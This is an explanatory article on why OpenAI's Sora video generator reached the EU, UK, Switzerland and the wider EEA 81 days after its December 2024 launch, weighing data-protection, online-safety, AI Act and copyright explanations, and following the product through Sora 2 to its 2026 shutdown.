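# OpenAI Sora's delayed availability in the EU and UK

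## The December 2024 launch and the reasons OpenAI gave

Sora was a video generator from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI previewed it in February 2024, opened it to paying customers on 9 December 2024 and had withdrawn it by the end of April 2026. The December launch covered every country where OpenAI offered ChatGPT, except the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the countries of the European Economic Area. Customers there got Sora on 28 February 2025, 81 days after everyone else. OpenAI attributed the delay to regulation but was vague about which regulations. Journalists and commentators suggested several, one of which a reporter credited to OpenAI.

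### What went on sale

The December version was Sora Turbo, a much faster model than the one OpenAI had previewed in February. Users could enter text, an image or a video and receive a new clip of up to 20 seconds at up to 1080p, the resolution of an ordinary high-definition television. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety document released with the launch, the model starts with a clip that looks like static and removes the noise over many steps until a scene that fits the request is left. OpenAI had trained it on public datasets and web crawls, non-public material from commercial partners, and feedback from staff and testers. The web crawls are relevant because two of the causes journalists later proposed for the delay, data protection and copyright, depend partly on what a company may collect from the internet.

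Sora came at no extra charge with two ChatGPT plans, Plus at $20 a month and Pro at $200 (MSPoweruser, *Sora is finally coming to EU and UK*). According to OpenAI's launch post, *Sora is here* (2024), Plus covered up to 50 clips a month at 480p, or fewer at 720p, and Pro allowed ten times as much use. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator for ChatGPT subscribers* reports that Plus clips were also limited to five seconds, while Pro clips could run the full 20. OpenAI already sold ChatGPT in the excluded countries, so Plus subscribers there had a plan with the same name but without Sora.

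Sora.com also had two public feeds, Featured and Recent, to which OpenAI continually added users' clips. These feeds brought duties that a private editing tool would mostly avoid, and OpenAI had built extensive moderation systems to handle them. Software checked prompts, uploads and finished videos, with stricter filters for the public feeds. Users could report clips. OpenAI combined automated checks with human reviewers, removed clips that broke its rules, and penalised the users who had made them but gave them a chance to respond. Only adults could use Sora, and most customers could not upload pictures of people at launch, a restriction ABC News featured in its headline, *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). All of this applied in the countries that had Sora from the first day, so OpenAI already had moderation systems in place when it turned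 to Europe.

### Where it was missing

In a footnote to its launch post, OpenAI wrote that people could use Sora wherever ChatGPT was available, "with the exception of the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area". It gave no reason for the exclusion but said it was working to widen access in the coming months.

Those three names cover separate legal systems. The European Union has 27 member states and makes laws that bind all of them. The European Economic Area (EEA) consists of the EU states plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. These last three belong to the EU's single market and adopt its market laws one at a time, often after a lag. Britain left the EU in 2020 and writes its own laws, but it kept a close copy of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data. Switzerland is in neither the EU nor the EEA. An EU statute alone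 cannot explain why Sora was unavailable in Britain and Switzerland, unless OpenAI found it simpler to treat the whole region the same way.

MSPoweruser's *Sora, as expected, is not yet available in Europe* included Iceland and Liechtenstein among the countries that had Sora, along with Albania, Serbia and Armenia, based on OpenAI's own list of supported countries. But Iceland and Liechtenstein are in the EEA, which the launch post excluded, so the list and the post could not both be right. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Sora is not available in Iceland*, a user reported finding the country on the list but still getting a notice that Sora was not available there yet. On 10 December another member, vb (2024), connected through a VPN, which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else, and hit the same block. "That's not supposed to happen," vb wrote, presumably trusting the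 list.

The launch post, not the list, was right about Iceland. No similar test exists for Liechtenstein, but OpenAI's February announcement suggests the post was right there too. *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain* (2025), an AFP news agency story in The Peninsula, reports that OpenAI named Norway, Liechtenstein and Iceland among the places where Sora was now available.

Europeans noticed the gap within hours. In the forum thread *Today is Day 3 of Shipmas 2024* (2024), one user pointed out that OpenAI supported Sora in Afghanistan but not in Sweden. Another, in Sweden, could not open a clip that an early customer had shared, and complained that they couldn't even watch videos. This may have been a login problem rather than a regional restriction. A third user replied that the link needed a login, and that OpenAI had stopped creating accounts because of heavy traffic.

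Given the traffic, OpenAI might also have left out a large market temporarily because it was short of computing capacity, rather than for legal reasons. This is a guess, since OpenAI never gave capacity as a reason for the delay in Europe and kept Sora available in most of the world.

A staggered release means offering a product in some countries later than in others. Non-release means never offering it in a country where the company could have sold it. Sora Turbo turned out to be a staggered release, but in December nobody outside OpenAI could be sure of that because the company had given no date. A stated reason is the cause a company gives for a delay, as distinct from one that other people infer or that evidence supports. Researchers have to make the same distinction when they study many delays together. For *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 language-model releases,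 the research organisation GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay, and it calls its attributions tentative. The study does not cover video generators.

### What OpenAI said, in order

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the first statement on the company's livestream on 9 December. He said OpenAI was going to "try our hardest" to launch in Europe and the UK, but "we don't have any timeline to share yet", as quoted by Futurism. investingLive's *OpenAI releases Sora video, goes live today outside of Europe* (2024) reports that he added that the wait would likely be long. The Decoder noted at the time that Altman had not explained the restriction.

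Someone on the livestream also said that OpenAI wanted to balance preventing illegal uses of Sora against "creative expression". Futurism attributes the remark to Rohan Sahai, Sora's product lead, while Davies, in *OpenAI releases AI video creator Sora*, attributes it to Altman. Futurism wondered whether the "illegal activity" was related to the staggered rollout, but acknowledged that OpenAI had not elaborated. The remark was about how strictly to moderate Sora in general, so it is weak evidence about the reasons for the European delay.

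Later that day, Altman wrote on X that the European release was late in order to "comply with regulation", according to an AFP report in The Peninsula. He warned that future OpenAI products might have "delayed launches" in Europe and that "there may be some we just can't offer". The Decoder updated its launch-day story to note that Altman still had not given the exact reason.

In the post, Altman said of Sora only that OpenAI had rules to comply with, which could mean that the product itself faced a legal obstacle or that the company had not finished its assessments and paperwork. His warning about products that OpenAI "just can't offer" sounds much more like a prohibition, but it concerned future products, and he did not say Sora was one of them. OpenAI also had more to gain from being broad in this post than in its other statements, because complaining about "regulation" puts pressure on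 European lawmakers in general without naming a particular duty that someone could check.

The most specific explanation came a day later and got far less attention. On the evening of 10 December, the regulatory news service MLex published Frank Hersey's *OpenAI video generator Sora not rolling out in UK, EU* (2024), based on what the company had told MLex. Hersey reports that OpenAI had held Sora back because UK and EU regulations carried additional compliance requirements, and that it cited online safety and content moderation regulation. This is Hersey's paraphrase, not a quotation, but it greatly narrows down which laws OpenAI might have meant. "Online safety" is close to the name of the UK's Online Safety Act, which deals with illegal and harmful content on online services, and the EU's Digital Services Act regulates content moderation. Neither phrase is a natural way to describe data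 protection, copyright or the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

"Additional compliance requirements" also suggests work to be done before a launch, which fits the launch post's promise of wider access within months better than a ban would. Sora's public feeds of users' videos are also the kind of feature that content rules cover. But the explanation does not mention Switzerland or identify any step that OpenAI still had to take. Apple was far more specific in June 2024 when, according to Techzine, it blamed the delay of its Apple Intelligence features in Europe on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

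Altman discussed European regulation again on 7 February 2025, on a panel at the Technical University of Berlin (BIFOLD, *The Age of AI*, 2025). By then, Sora had been unavailable in Europe for 60 days. Asked about the AI Act, he said "we will comply with the law", according to the AFP report in Courthouse News' *OpenAI's Altman warns EU regulation may hold Europe back* (2025). He said that different regulatory regimes had benefits but that there would also be economic effects, and that OpenAI wanted to deploy its products in Europe as quickly as elsewhere. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that he left it to the European people to decide how to set the rules.

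Neither account of the Berlin panel mentions Sora. The questioner raised the AI Act and Altman promised to obey it, so his answer should not be read as a belated admission that the Act had delayed Sora. The two lines Hersey got from the company in December are better evidence of OpenAI's stated reason for the delay. In the same week as the panel, OpenAI also announced that some European customers could keep their data within the EU. This is weak evidence of data protection trouble with Sora, because the products PYMNTS lists for that offer were ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and the interface for developers, and Sora was not part of the Enterprise or Edu plans.

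### The causes that others supplied

Much of the coverage blamed regulation without elaborating, and differed mainly in how openly writers acknowledged that they were guessing. Davies, at Euronews, wrote that the absence was "possibly due to regulations" and pointed to earlier OpenAI products that had reached Europe late. investingLive attributed the wait to Europe's "tight regulations" immediately after reporting Altman's remarks, so a quick reader could think the explanation was his. By January, Fortune (2025) was treating the cause as settled, calling Sora the latest "casualty" of regulatory frameworks in the EU and UK.

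Writers who named a law most often named GDPR. MSPoweruser's December article reasoned that video models need a lot of data, that the EU is strict about data, and that GDPR had complicated earlier launches. It quoted OpenAI on where Sora was available but not on why. Futurism compared the delay with that of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in Europe, which it thought was likely due to GDPR, and said only that regulation "may once again" be the problem. When Sora reached Europe in February, MSPoweruser stated as fact that GDPR was why it had been unavailable, because videos might contain personal data. The theory is reasonable, but MSPoweruser did not attribute it to OpenAI either time.

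Press reports linked the delay to the AI Act partly by paraphrasing Altman. AFP quoted his phrase as "comply with regulation", with no mention of artificial intelligence. The Decoder's launch-day update paraphrased this as AI regulations in the region. In February, The Decoder's *OpenAI brings Sora video generator to UK and EU* said Altman had attributed the delay partly to "EU artificial intelligence regulations", which most readers would take to mean the AI Act. Rissanen, in *Sora AI could be the future of creativity, but Europe must wait*, blamed strict AI regulations for Sora's absence from the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, although the AI Act is an EU law, and cited no statement from OpenAI. heise online's *Storytelling tool* reported that Altman had referred to "regional restrictions" at the launch. The Decoder's launch-day article uses the same phrase, but as the writer's own description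 of what Altman had failed to explain.

A reporter did attribute one explanation, copyright, to OpenAI. Srinivasaragavan (2024), in *OpenAI releases Sora, its text-to-video generator*, wrote that OpenAI had said in its announcement that it had no timeline for the UK or Europe "due to copyright issues". The launch post contains no such statement, and The Decoder had noted that Altman gave no explanation on the livestream. Futurism raised copyright on the same day, but as one of several legal worries Sora might create. Unless OpenAI made a remark the other reporters missed, the attribution looks like a mistake.

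The AI Accelerator Institute came closest to OpenAI's own account, writing that the company was restricting access while it dealt with the Online Safety Act, the Digital Services Act and GDPR, though it too quoted nobody from OpenAI. The first two laws match what OpenAI told MLex, but OpenAI is not on record as citing GDPR in connection with Sora before the European release.

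## Which laws could explain the gap

OpenAI told MLex that online safety and content moderation rules had kept Sora out of the UK and EU, but it did not name a statute. Reporters also suggested data protection law, the AI Act and copyright. A law is a stronger candidate if its duties already applied on 9 December 2024, if it covers every country OpenAI left out, and if something about it changed or became clearer by 28 February 2025. It is a weaker candidate if rival video generators were on sale in Europe under the same law. Even a law that passes all these tests may not have caused the delay.

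No European law amounted to a ban on AI video generators, since Runway, an American company, and Kling, a service of the Chinese company Kuaishou, were both taking European customers by December 2024. When Sora reached Europe, The Decoder listed Runway's Gen-3 Alpha, Kling, Google's Veo 2, Adobe's Firefly Video Model and Tencent's HunyuanVideo among its competitors. OpenAI had more to lose from a careless launch than Runway did, because it was far better known and Italy had already cut off ChatGPT once. Tencent also held back, publishing HunyuanVideo in December 2024 under a licence that did not extend to the EU, Britain or South Korea.

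### The AI Act

The AI Act is the easiest law to rule out. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties started later, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. Bans on certain practices and a duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use applied from 2 February 2025. Rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. These require documentation, information for companies that build on a model, and steps to comply with copyright law, with further duties for models that pose systemic risk. Regulation 2026/1744 later revised the schedule for several of the Act's high-risk obligations, which concern uses such as hiring rather than video generation.

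The Act's most obviously relevant requirement for a video generator is the duty to mark its output as artificial. This duty was originally due to take effect in August 2026, and the later amendments did not bring it forward. OpenAI was already doing much of what it requires. Srinivasaragavan reports that Sora's clips had visible watermarks by default and metadata identifying them as AI-generated.

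On 9 December, OpenAI had almost nothing to comply with under the AI Act. The only change during the gap was that the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation took effect. An ordinary video generator does none of these things, but the bans did make the law stricter, so if OpenAI had been worried about the Act, December would have been a better time to launch than late February.

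The Act had also come up in October 2024, when OpenAI released ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in Britain but not in the EU, and the press pointed to the Act's ban on inferring people's emotions. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, found the connection unclear because the ban applies only in workplaces and educational institutions. OpenAI announced the EU release on 22 October, more than three months before the ban took effect.

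The Act also does not explain the delay in countries it did not cover. It does not bind Britain or Switzerland, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had not yet adopted it in December 2024. OpenAI could have wanted time to prepare for upcoming duties, but that reason would also have applied to ChatGPT, which stayed on sale in all of these countries.

### Data protection

Data protection law is a much better candidate. Every excluded country had such a law when Sora came out. The GDPR had applied since 2018, the UK had a close copy of it, and Switzerland's revised data protection act had been in force since September 2023.

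Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six permitted grounds, called legal bases, for any use of personal data. A recognisable face in a video is personal data even without a name attached. OpenAI trained Sora partly on web crawls and could hardly have asked everyone in the footage for consent, so its most likely legal basis was "legitimate interests". The same issue arises when a customer uploads footage of a friend, or when Sora produces a clip that resembles a real person. If a new use of data is likely to pose a high risk to people, the company must first complete an impact assessment, which can delay a launch even if no regulator forbids it.

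The UK rules are nearly identical. Swiss law is less strict about legal basis, since a private company needs a justification only if its use of data infringes someone's personality rights. But it also requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an investigation into Sora on 8 March 2024, three weeks after OpenAI first showed the model, according to Garante Privacy's *Press room*. It gave OpenAI 20 days to answer its questions, which are listed most fully in *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2024), a notice from the Polish regulator UODO. The Garante asked whether Sora was or would be available in the EU, how OpenAI had trained it, where the data came from, and whether they included sensitive information such as people's health, political opinions or sexuality. If OpenAI planned to offer Sora in the EU, the Garante also wanted to know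 whether the company's legal basis and the way it informed users and non-users complied with the GDPR. The Garante made no specific accusation, Insurance Journal (2024) reported.

The Garante asked these questions without ordering OpenAI to keep Sora out of Italy. But OpenAI knew nine months before the launch that at least one regulator would want answers about training data. It also knew what the Garante could do, because in March 2023 the Garante had temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI responded within weeks with a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check.

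On 20 December 2024, while Sora was still unavailable in the EU, Garante Privacy (2024) announced a €15 million fine in that older case and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, told users too little, failed to report a data breach and failed to verify ages. The decision concerned ChatGPT, not Sora, but the finding about training would worry any company about to release another model trained on web data.

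In March 2025 a Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the same court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator, and Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish regulator. The judge did not examine OpenAI's other objections, so the annulment does not mean that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully. When the judgment came out, the Cross-Border Data Forum considered an appeal a real possibility.

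OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT in Italy while the fine was in force, and it released Sora there three weeks before the court suspended the fine. The unresolved dispute over training data evidently did not stop OpenAI from launching Sora in Italy.

Under the court's reasoning, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) was probably the most important regulator for Sora in the EU, and it could slow products down informally. In Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*, DPC commissioner Dale Sunderland said OpenAI and other large companies were asking for the DPC's views on new AI products, and that Google had agreed to delay and change its Gemini chatbot after such talks. Sunderland did not mention Sora, and the products under discussion were mainly language models. Still, the Gemini case shows how data protection law could have delayed Sora without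 a public decision.

The clearest legal development during the gap was in data protection law. In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The board's rules gave it at most 14 weeks to respond, so anyone following the procedure could expect an answer before Christmas. The board adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* on 17 December 2024, eight days after Sora's launch.

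In the opinion, the board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training and running an AI model if the company passes a three-step test. First, its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Second, it must need the data and have no less intrusive way to achieve the same end. Third, the interests or rights of the people whose data it uses must not override the company's interest. This depends partly on whether those people could have expected such a use and whether they knew their data was online. Safeguards beyond those the GDPR requires can help a company pass the test.

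The board also considered the effects of training a model unlawfully. If nobody is likely to be able to extract personal data from the finished model, it can count as anonymous, and the unlawful training should not affect its later operation. If personal data remain in the model and the company that trained it also runs it, regulators have to decide case by case whether the unlawful training affects its operation. The second situation could have applied to Sora, since OpenAI both trained and operated it.

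Sunderland said the opinion would support the DPC's talks with companies "before they launch on the EU market" (Irish Data Protection Commission, 2024). OpenAI could reasonably have waited for the opinion and then spent January and February checking Sora against the test. But the opinion did not approve any product, left most judgements to individual cases and did not bind Britain or Switzerland. The EDPB was still drafting separate guidelines on web scraping, which OpenAI had used to collect some of Sora's training data.

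Other facts count against data protection as the cause. Brazil and Serbia both have data protection laws modelled on the GDPR, yet OpenAI offered ChatGPT in both countries and so launched Sora there in December. If data protection was the obstacle, the problem was probably European enforcement rather than the text of the rules. Companies have also been willing to blame data protection law for delays. Taylor Wessing notes that Meta attributed a delay to its AI products in Europe to GDPR compliance in 2024, whereas OpenAI gave a different reason when MLex asked about Sora.

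### Online safety

OpenAI cited online safety and content moderation regulation. Sora came under such laws mainly because its public feeds made it resemble a small video-sharing site.

In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), dated 8 November, a month before Sora's launch, the British communications regulator Ofcom explained that a site where people share AI-generated images or videos with other users is a "user-to-user service" under the Online Safety Act. The Act treats such clips the same as videos that people film themselves. Providers have to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal or harmful content, take proportionate measures against it and make it easy to report. Ofcom's draft codes also called for a well-resourced moderation team and a named person responsible for compliance.

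A separate part of the Act requires tools that can generate pornography to use highly effective age checks. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the date for these checks was 17 January 2025, and providers could avoid the duty by blocking pornographic output, for example with keyword filters. OpenAI already filtered Sora's prompts and videos, so the risk assessment was probably the larger task.

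None of the Online Safety Act's user-to-user duties applied when Sora launched on 9 December 2024. Ofcom, the regulator, had written in November that they were "not yet live". They started on 16 December, when Ofcom published its final codes and guidance on illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Time for tech firms to act* (2024), providers then had three months to complete their risk assessments, and the codes contained more than 40 safety measures to introduce from March. The assessments were due by 16 March 2025, and the duty to put protective measures in place took effect the next day, according to *Online Safety Act in force* (2025) by SCL, a British association for technology lawyers.

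OpenAI released Sora in Britain 16 days before that deadline, so the Act can't have made it illegal to launch there in December. Waiting until February didn't help OpenAI avoid the duties, but it could have helped the company learn what they were. On 9 December OpenAI would have been working from draft codes, and by late February it had had the final ones for ten weeks.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) had been fully in force since February 2024. Under it, services that store users' material and spread it to the public must let people report illegal content, tell users why they removed a post, handle complaints and publish regular reports on their moderation. Sora already had reporting tools, human reviewers and a way for penalised users to respond, so OpenAI probably only had to adapt these to the DSA's requirements, which could plausibly take some weeks. No important DSA duty began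 or ended during the 81 days, so if this law was the cause, the delay ended because OpenAI finished its preparations.

OpenAI already had a product of this kind in Europe, which weakens the case for online safety law as the explanation. Since January 2024 it had let users publish custom chatbots in its GPT Store, and Ofcom's letter describes services with user-made chatbots as user-to-user services too. The compliance work was therefore not entirely new to OpenAI. But a feed of realistic video carries more risk than a catalogue of chatbots and would have needed its own assessment, so online safety law could still explain the gap.

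Comparing Sora with existing rivals is also less informative for these duties than for other laws, because the duties depend on whether users can see one another's clips. A generator without a public feed could be on sale in Europe with far fewer obligations.

### Copyright

Copyright law applied everywhere in December, but the rules on AI training differed. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them, even commercially, unless the rights holder has opted out. Britain's equivalent exception covers only non-commercial research, and Switzerland's covers scientific research. Any copying OpenAI did in Britain therefore carried more legal risk than copying in the EU. But copyright is territorial, so training in the United States falls mainly under American law. Offering the finished product in Europe raises the narrower question of whether its clips reproduce protected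 works.

Copyright could have worried OpenAI's lawyers, but it does not explain why the delay ended on 28 February. Nothing had happened by then that would have removed the risk. The AI Act's copyright duties were still five months away, and the British government's plans to change the law were still in dispute. OpenAI had also sold ChatGPT across Europe despite having trained it on material from the web.

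### Comparing the candidates

| Law | Did its duties apply on 9 December 2024? | Did it cover every excluded country? | What changed by 28 February 2025? | Were rivals on sale under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Almost none | No, only the EU | Bans began on 2 February | Yes |
| GDPR, UK GDPR and Swiss act | Yes | Yes, as separate laws | EDPB opinion on 17 December, for the EEA only | Yes |
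| Digital Services Act | Yes | No, only the EU | No important change | Yes, with fewer duties if they had no public feed |
| Online Safety Act | No, they began on 16 December | No, only the UK | Final codes and guidance on 16 December | Yes, with fewer duties if they had no public feed |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes, as separate laws | Nothing settled | Yes |

A release at the end of February fits the two best candidates equally well, because Ofcom published its final codes on 16 December and the EDPB adopted its opinion the next day. The timing is also consistent with OpenAI working through both at once.

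The list of excluded countries fits data protection law better than the DSA or the Online Safety Act, which together leave out four of them. Switzerland has neither law, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had not yet adopted the DSA. The obvious explanation for their exclusion is that OpenAI treated Europe as one market for convenience. The four countries have about 15 million people, compared with more than 500 million in the EU and Britain, so a separate launch may not have been worth the trouble. OpenAI also has a single set of consumer terms for residents of the EEA, Switzerland and Britain. The explanation Hersey reports covers only the UK and the EU, as one would expect if OpenAI simply grouped the smaller countries with them.

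OpenAI could have excluded a different group of countries. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, for example, excluded the EU and Britain but not Switzerland or Norway. Two months before Sora's release, OpenAI had launched Advanced Voice Mode in Britain before the EU, so convenience is a weak explanation for Britain's exclusion from Sora. Britain probably had its own legal obstacle, which could have been the Online Safety Act or the UK GDPR.

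Online safety law is the more likely explanation of the two, because OpenAI named it and Sora's feeds made it relevant. But this remains unproven. A regulator's request that OpenAI wait, or a compliance assessment that OpenAI completed in February, would show what delayed Sora, but neither is publicly known.

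## The European release in February 2025 and what followed

OpenAI opened Sora to European subscribers on 28 February 2025. In a post on X that AFP quoted in The Peninsula, it named "the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Liechtenstein and Iceland", the whole area it had left out in December. The simultaneous release is further evidence that OpenAI treated the region as a single market.

A few Europeans had been using Sora for much longer. The trade magazine Broadcast reports that OpenAI had worked with a select group across the continent, including the British artists Josephine Miller and Jon Uriarte, and showed some of their videos at the release. Miller was one of the first ten people to test Sora, according to heise online.

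heise also asked OpenAI about the wait, and the answer was that talks with regulators had simply taken a little longer. This is a paraphrase, and it doesn't identify the regulators or what they discussed. But it does add something to what OpenAI told MLex in December, when it cited online safety and content moderation rules. If the answer is accurate, OpenAI was not only doing paperwork on its own during the gap, and the release date depended partly on how long other people took. It doesn't follow that a regulator told OpenAI to wait. Companies don't normally need a regulator's permission to launch a product like Sora, so the talks may have been voluntary. They also could have been about data protection as easily as online safety, since the Irish Data Protection Commission was regularly talking to AI companies before their launches.

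heise was not entirely convinced. It commented that when AI companies hold products back from the EU, it is often unclear whether they face a real legal problem or want to put pressure on regulators and the public. Altman's December warning about products OpenAI "just can't offer" fits the second possibility. The release itself fits it less well, because European lawmakers had not relaxed any of the relevant rules by the time OpenAI gave in and launched.

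### Was the European version different?

The EU version of Sora apparently had no differences that customers could see. Techzine's *Sora is now available in the EU, was patience a virtue?* found it entirely in line with what US users already had. Prices were in euros, at €23 a month for Plus and €229 for Pro, but Thurrott's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generation Model is Now Available in the EU* lists the same monthly limits that OpenAI had announced in December.

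Press reports disagreed about those limits. AFP reported that Plus subscribers could make clips of around 20 seconds, and The Decoder reported that they could make 50 clips a month at 720p. The most reliable account is probably TechRadar's *OpenAI Sora is now available in the UK and EU*, whose writer tested Sora in England with a Plus subscription. His clips could last five seconds at most. He had 1,000 credits a month and a widescreen clip at 720p used 60, so he could make 16 of them a month. This is consistent with the allowance OpenAI had announced in December.

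In its report on the European release, AFP described a general, temporary restriction on videos of real people. OpenAI had also restricted uploads of pictures of people in America since the December launch. The restriction therefore does not appear to be specific to Europe, although data protection law makes this the feature where a special European rule would be least surprising.

The data settings don't show a regional difference either. *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which OpenAI updated in March 2026, said the company might train its models on users' Sora content unless they opted out, and listed no exception for Europe. Sora had its own switch for this, so customers who had turned off training in ChatGPT's settings still had to turn it off in Sora. OpenAI does have a separate *Europe privacy policy*, which covers the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland,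 the same countries that had to wait for Sora. Both pages are from 2026, so they are only indirect evidence about the rules on release day.

If any feature of Sora had been illegal in Europe in December, OpenAI would have had to change or remove it, because the law was no looser in February. The unchanged product is therefore good evidence against a legal ban on anything customers could see. Compliance work could still have caused the delay, because a company can spend weeks on risk assessments, complaint procedures and records without changing what customers see.

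OpenAI's yearly reports under the DSA show some of this hidden work. Its report for 2024 covered ChatGPT, its search tool, custom chatbots and the store that offers them, and two forums, but not Sora. A year later, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* added "Sora 1", the company's name by then for the original product. For each service listed, OpenAI must record how many notices of illegal content it received, how quickly it acted, what it removed on its own initiative, and how many users complained. It publishes these figures in a standard EU template. The law also requires OpenAI to have contact points for authorities and users.

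Releasing Sora in the EU did create extra DSA work, but adding a product to a system OpenAI already had should not have taken 81 days on its own. A new risk assessment for the UK, or a long exchange with a regulator, could have taken longer. One would also expect the product to be unchanged if the delay had a non-legal cause, such as a shortage of computing capacity.

### The reception

The first reactions were lukewarm. TechRadar's writer called his clips "rudimentary, janky, and generic", but admitted he might need better prompts. AFP noticed illegible text and uncanny movements even in the videos artists had made for OpenAI. The Decoder pointed out that many rival generators now offered comparable or better features.

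Techzine concluded that two months without Sora seemed "surmountable" for Europe. It was more worried about European companies that might want to build a rival, because they have to comply with the same laws before they can launch at all, while an American company can start earning money elsewhere.

OpenAI released Sora in Britain during a dispute over copyright. The government had proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and its public consultation had closed on 25 February, three days before the release. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, was one of the plan's leading opponents. She wanted AI companies to disclose which works they used and to follow British copyright law when using them. OpenAI's safety document from December had described Sora's training data by broad type but did not list the works.

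This dispute was about training that had already happened, which delaying Sora's British release further would not have undone. OpenAI evidently did not think it had to wait for the government to decide.

### Sora 2 stays out of Europe

For a few months, Europe seemed to have caught up. In June 2025, Microsoft put the original Sora model into Bing Video Creator, a free tool that PetaPixel's *You Can Now Use OpenAI’s Video Generator Sora on Microsoft Bing* (2025) describes as rolling out everywhere except China and Russia.

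On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a better model that also produced speech and sound effects, alongside a new social app for the iPhone. Users scrolled through a personalised feed of one another's AI videos. They could also record their face and voice once and let friends put them into new scenes. OpenAI announced in *Sora 2 is here* that it was starting in the US and Canada "with the intent to quickly expand to additional countries". It gave no reason for starting with those two countries.

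The expansion reached Asia a month later. BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025) reports that Japan, South Korea, Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam got the app around 30 October. An Android version followed on 4 November in the same seven countries, according to Thurrott (2025). Gizmodo's *Sora 2 Outside the US and Canada* (2026) found that Europe, Britain, Australia and India never received the app.

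In the OpenAI forum thread *Sora2 availability in EU (DACH)*, a user in central Europe reported that the app store was blocking the download and that OpenAI's list of supported countries for Sora 2 contained no EU members. The user asked whether there was a timetable. In another thread, *International Sora access help*, OpenAI's support staff explained that the company kept two lists, a long one for the original Sora on the web and one for Sora 2 that then contained only the US and Canada. On the website, a subscriber in South Africa, which was on the long list, kept getting a notice that Sora was unavailable there until they found a button for returning to the original version.

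*Sora UK 2026* (Gray, 2026) states that OpenAI gave no specific reason for leaving Britain out. This overlooks what the company told MLex about the first Sora, but it appears to be right for Sora 2. Regulation is a plausible guess, because a personalised feed, private messages, teenage users and stored recordings of people's faces and voices would all have raised harder legal questions than the original website did. However, most of the world did not have the app either, so a specifically European obstacle is not needed to explain its absence. Australia also lacked the app, but this is weak evidence either way because Australia has strict online safety rules too. The app was free at first and expensive to run, which would be reason enough to add countries slowly.

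Europeans could probably still use the Sora 2 model through other services. OpenAI began selling it to developers on 6 October 2025 through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software (TechInformed, 2026). OpenAI offers its API in EU countries such as Austria and Belgium, although its list of countries is not specific to Sora. Microsoft also sold Sora 2 through its Azure cloud service. In a support thread started by Жакенулы (2026), a Microsoft moderator wrote in February 2026 that customers could now set up Sora 2 in Azure's Sweden Central region, so Microsoft was running the model on servers inside the EU. Microsoft also moved Bing Video Creator to Sora 2 and made it free to all users, according to Neowin's *Bing Video Creator is now powered by OpenAI's Sora 2*. The earlier version had been available in nearly every country, so Europeans could most likely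 use this one too.

Europe, then, mainly went without OpenAI's social app. The feed and the recordings of users may have been the problem, which would fit the online safety explanation OpenAI had given for the first delay. A shortage of computing power would explain the pattern equally well, because developers paid for each video and most users of the app did not.

### The closure

By early 2026 OpenAI no longer wanted to maintain two versions of Sora. It withdrew the original in the United States on 13 March, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Sora 2 became the only version there. Countries without Sora 2 kept the original, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI sunsets Sora app after 6 months of scrutiny* (2026). Europeans had never received Sora 2, so they still had the original for its last six weeks.

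OpenAI announced on 24 March that it was shutting Sora down. The decision looks sudden from the outside, since the company had expanded the API on 12 March and added a video editor on 19 March. On 23 March, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) still described how Sora 2 users could make videos from photos of family and friends, provided they confirmed that everyone pictured had agreed.

The reasons OpenAI gave for ending Sora were unrelated to Europe. A spokesperson told CBS News (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*) that OpenAI was ending Sora "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that the team would move to robotics research. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power when OpenAI wanted to put its chips and money into business products. Gizmodo cites estimates that Sora cost about $1 million a day to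 run, and that its users peaked near one million before falling by more than half. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) also describes complaints about deepfakes from advocacy groups and the families of dead celebrities, but these came largely from the US.

OpenAI closed the app and website worldwide on 26 April 2026 and the API on 24 September, the dates it had set in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

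| Product | Start in the US | Start in the EEA, UK and Switzerland | End |
|---|---|---|---|
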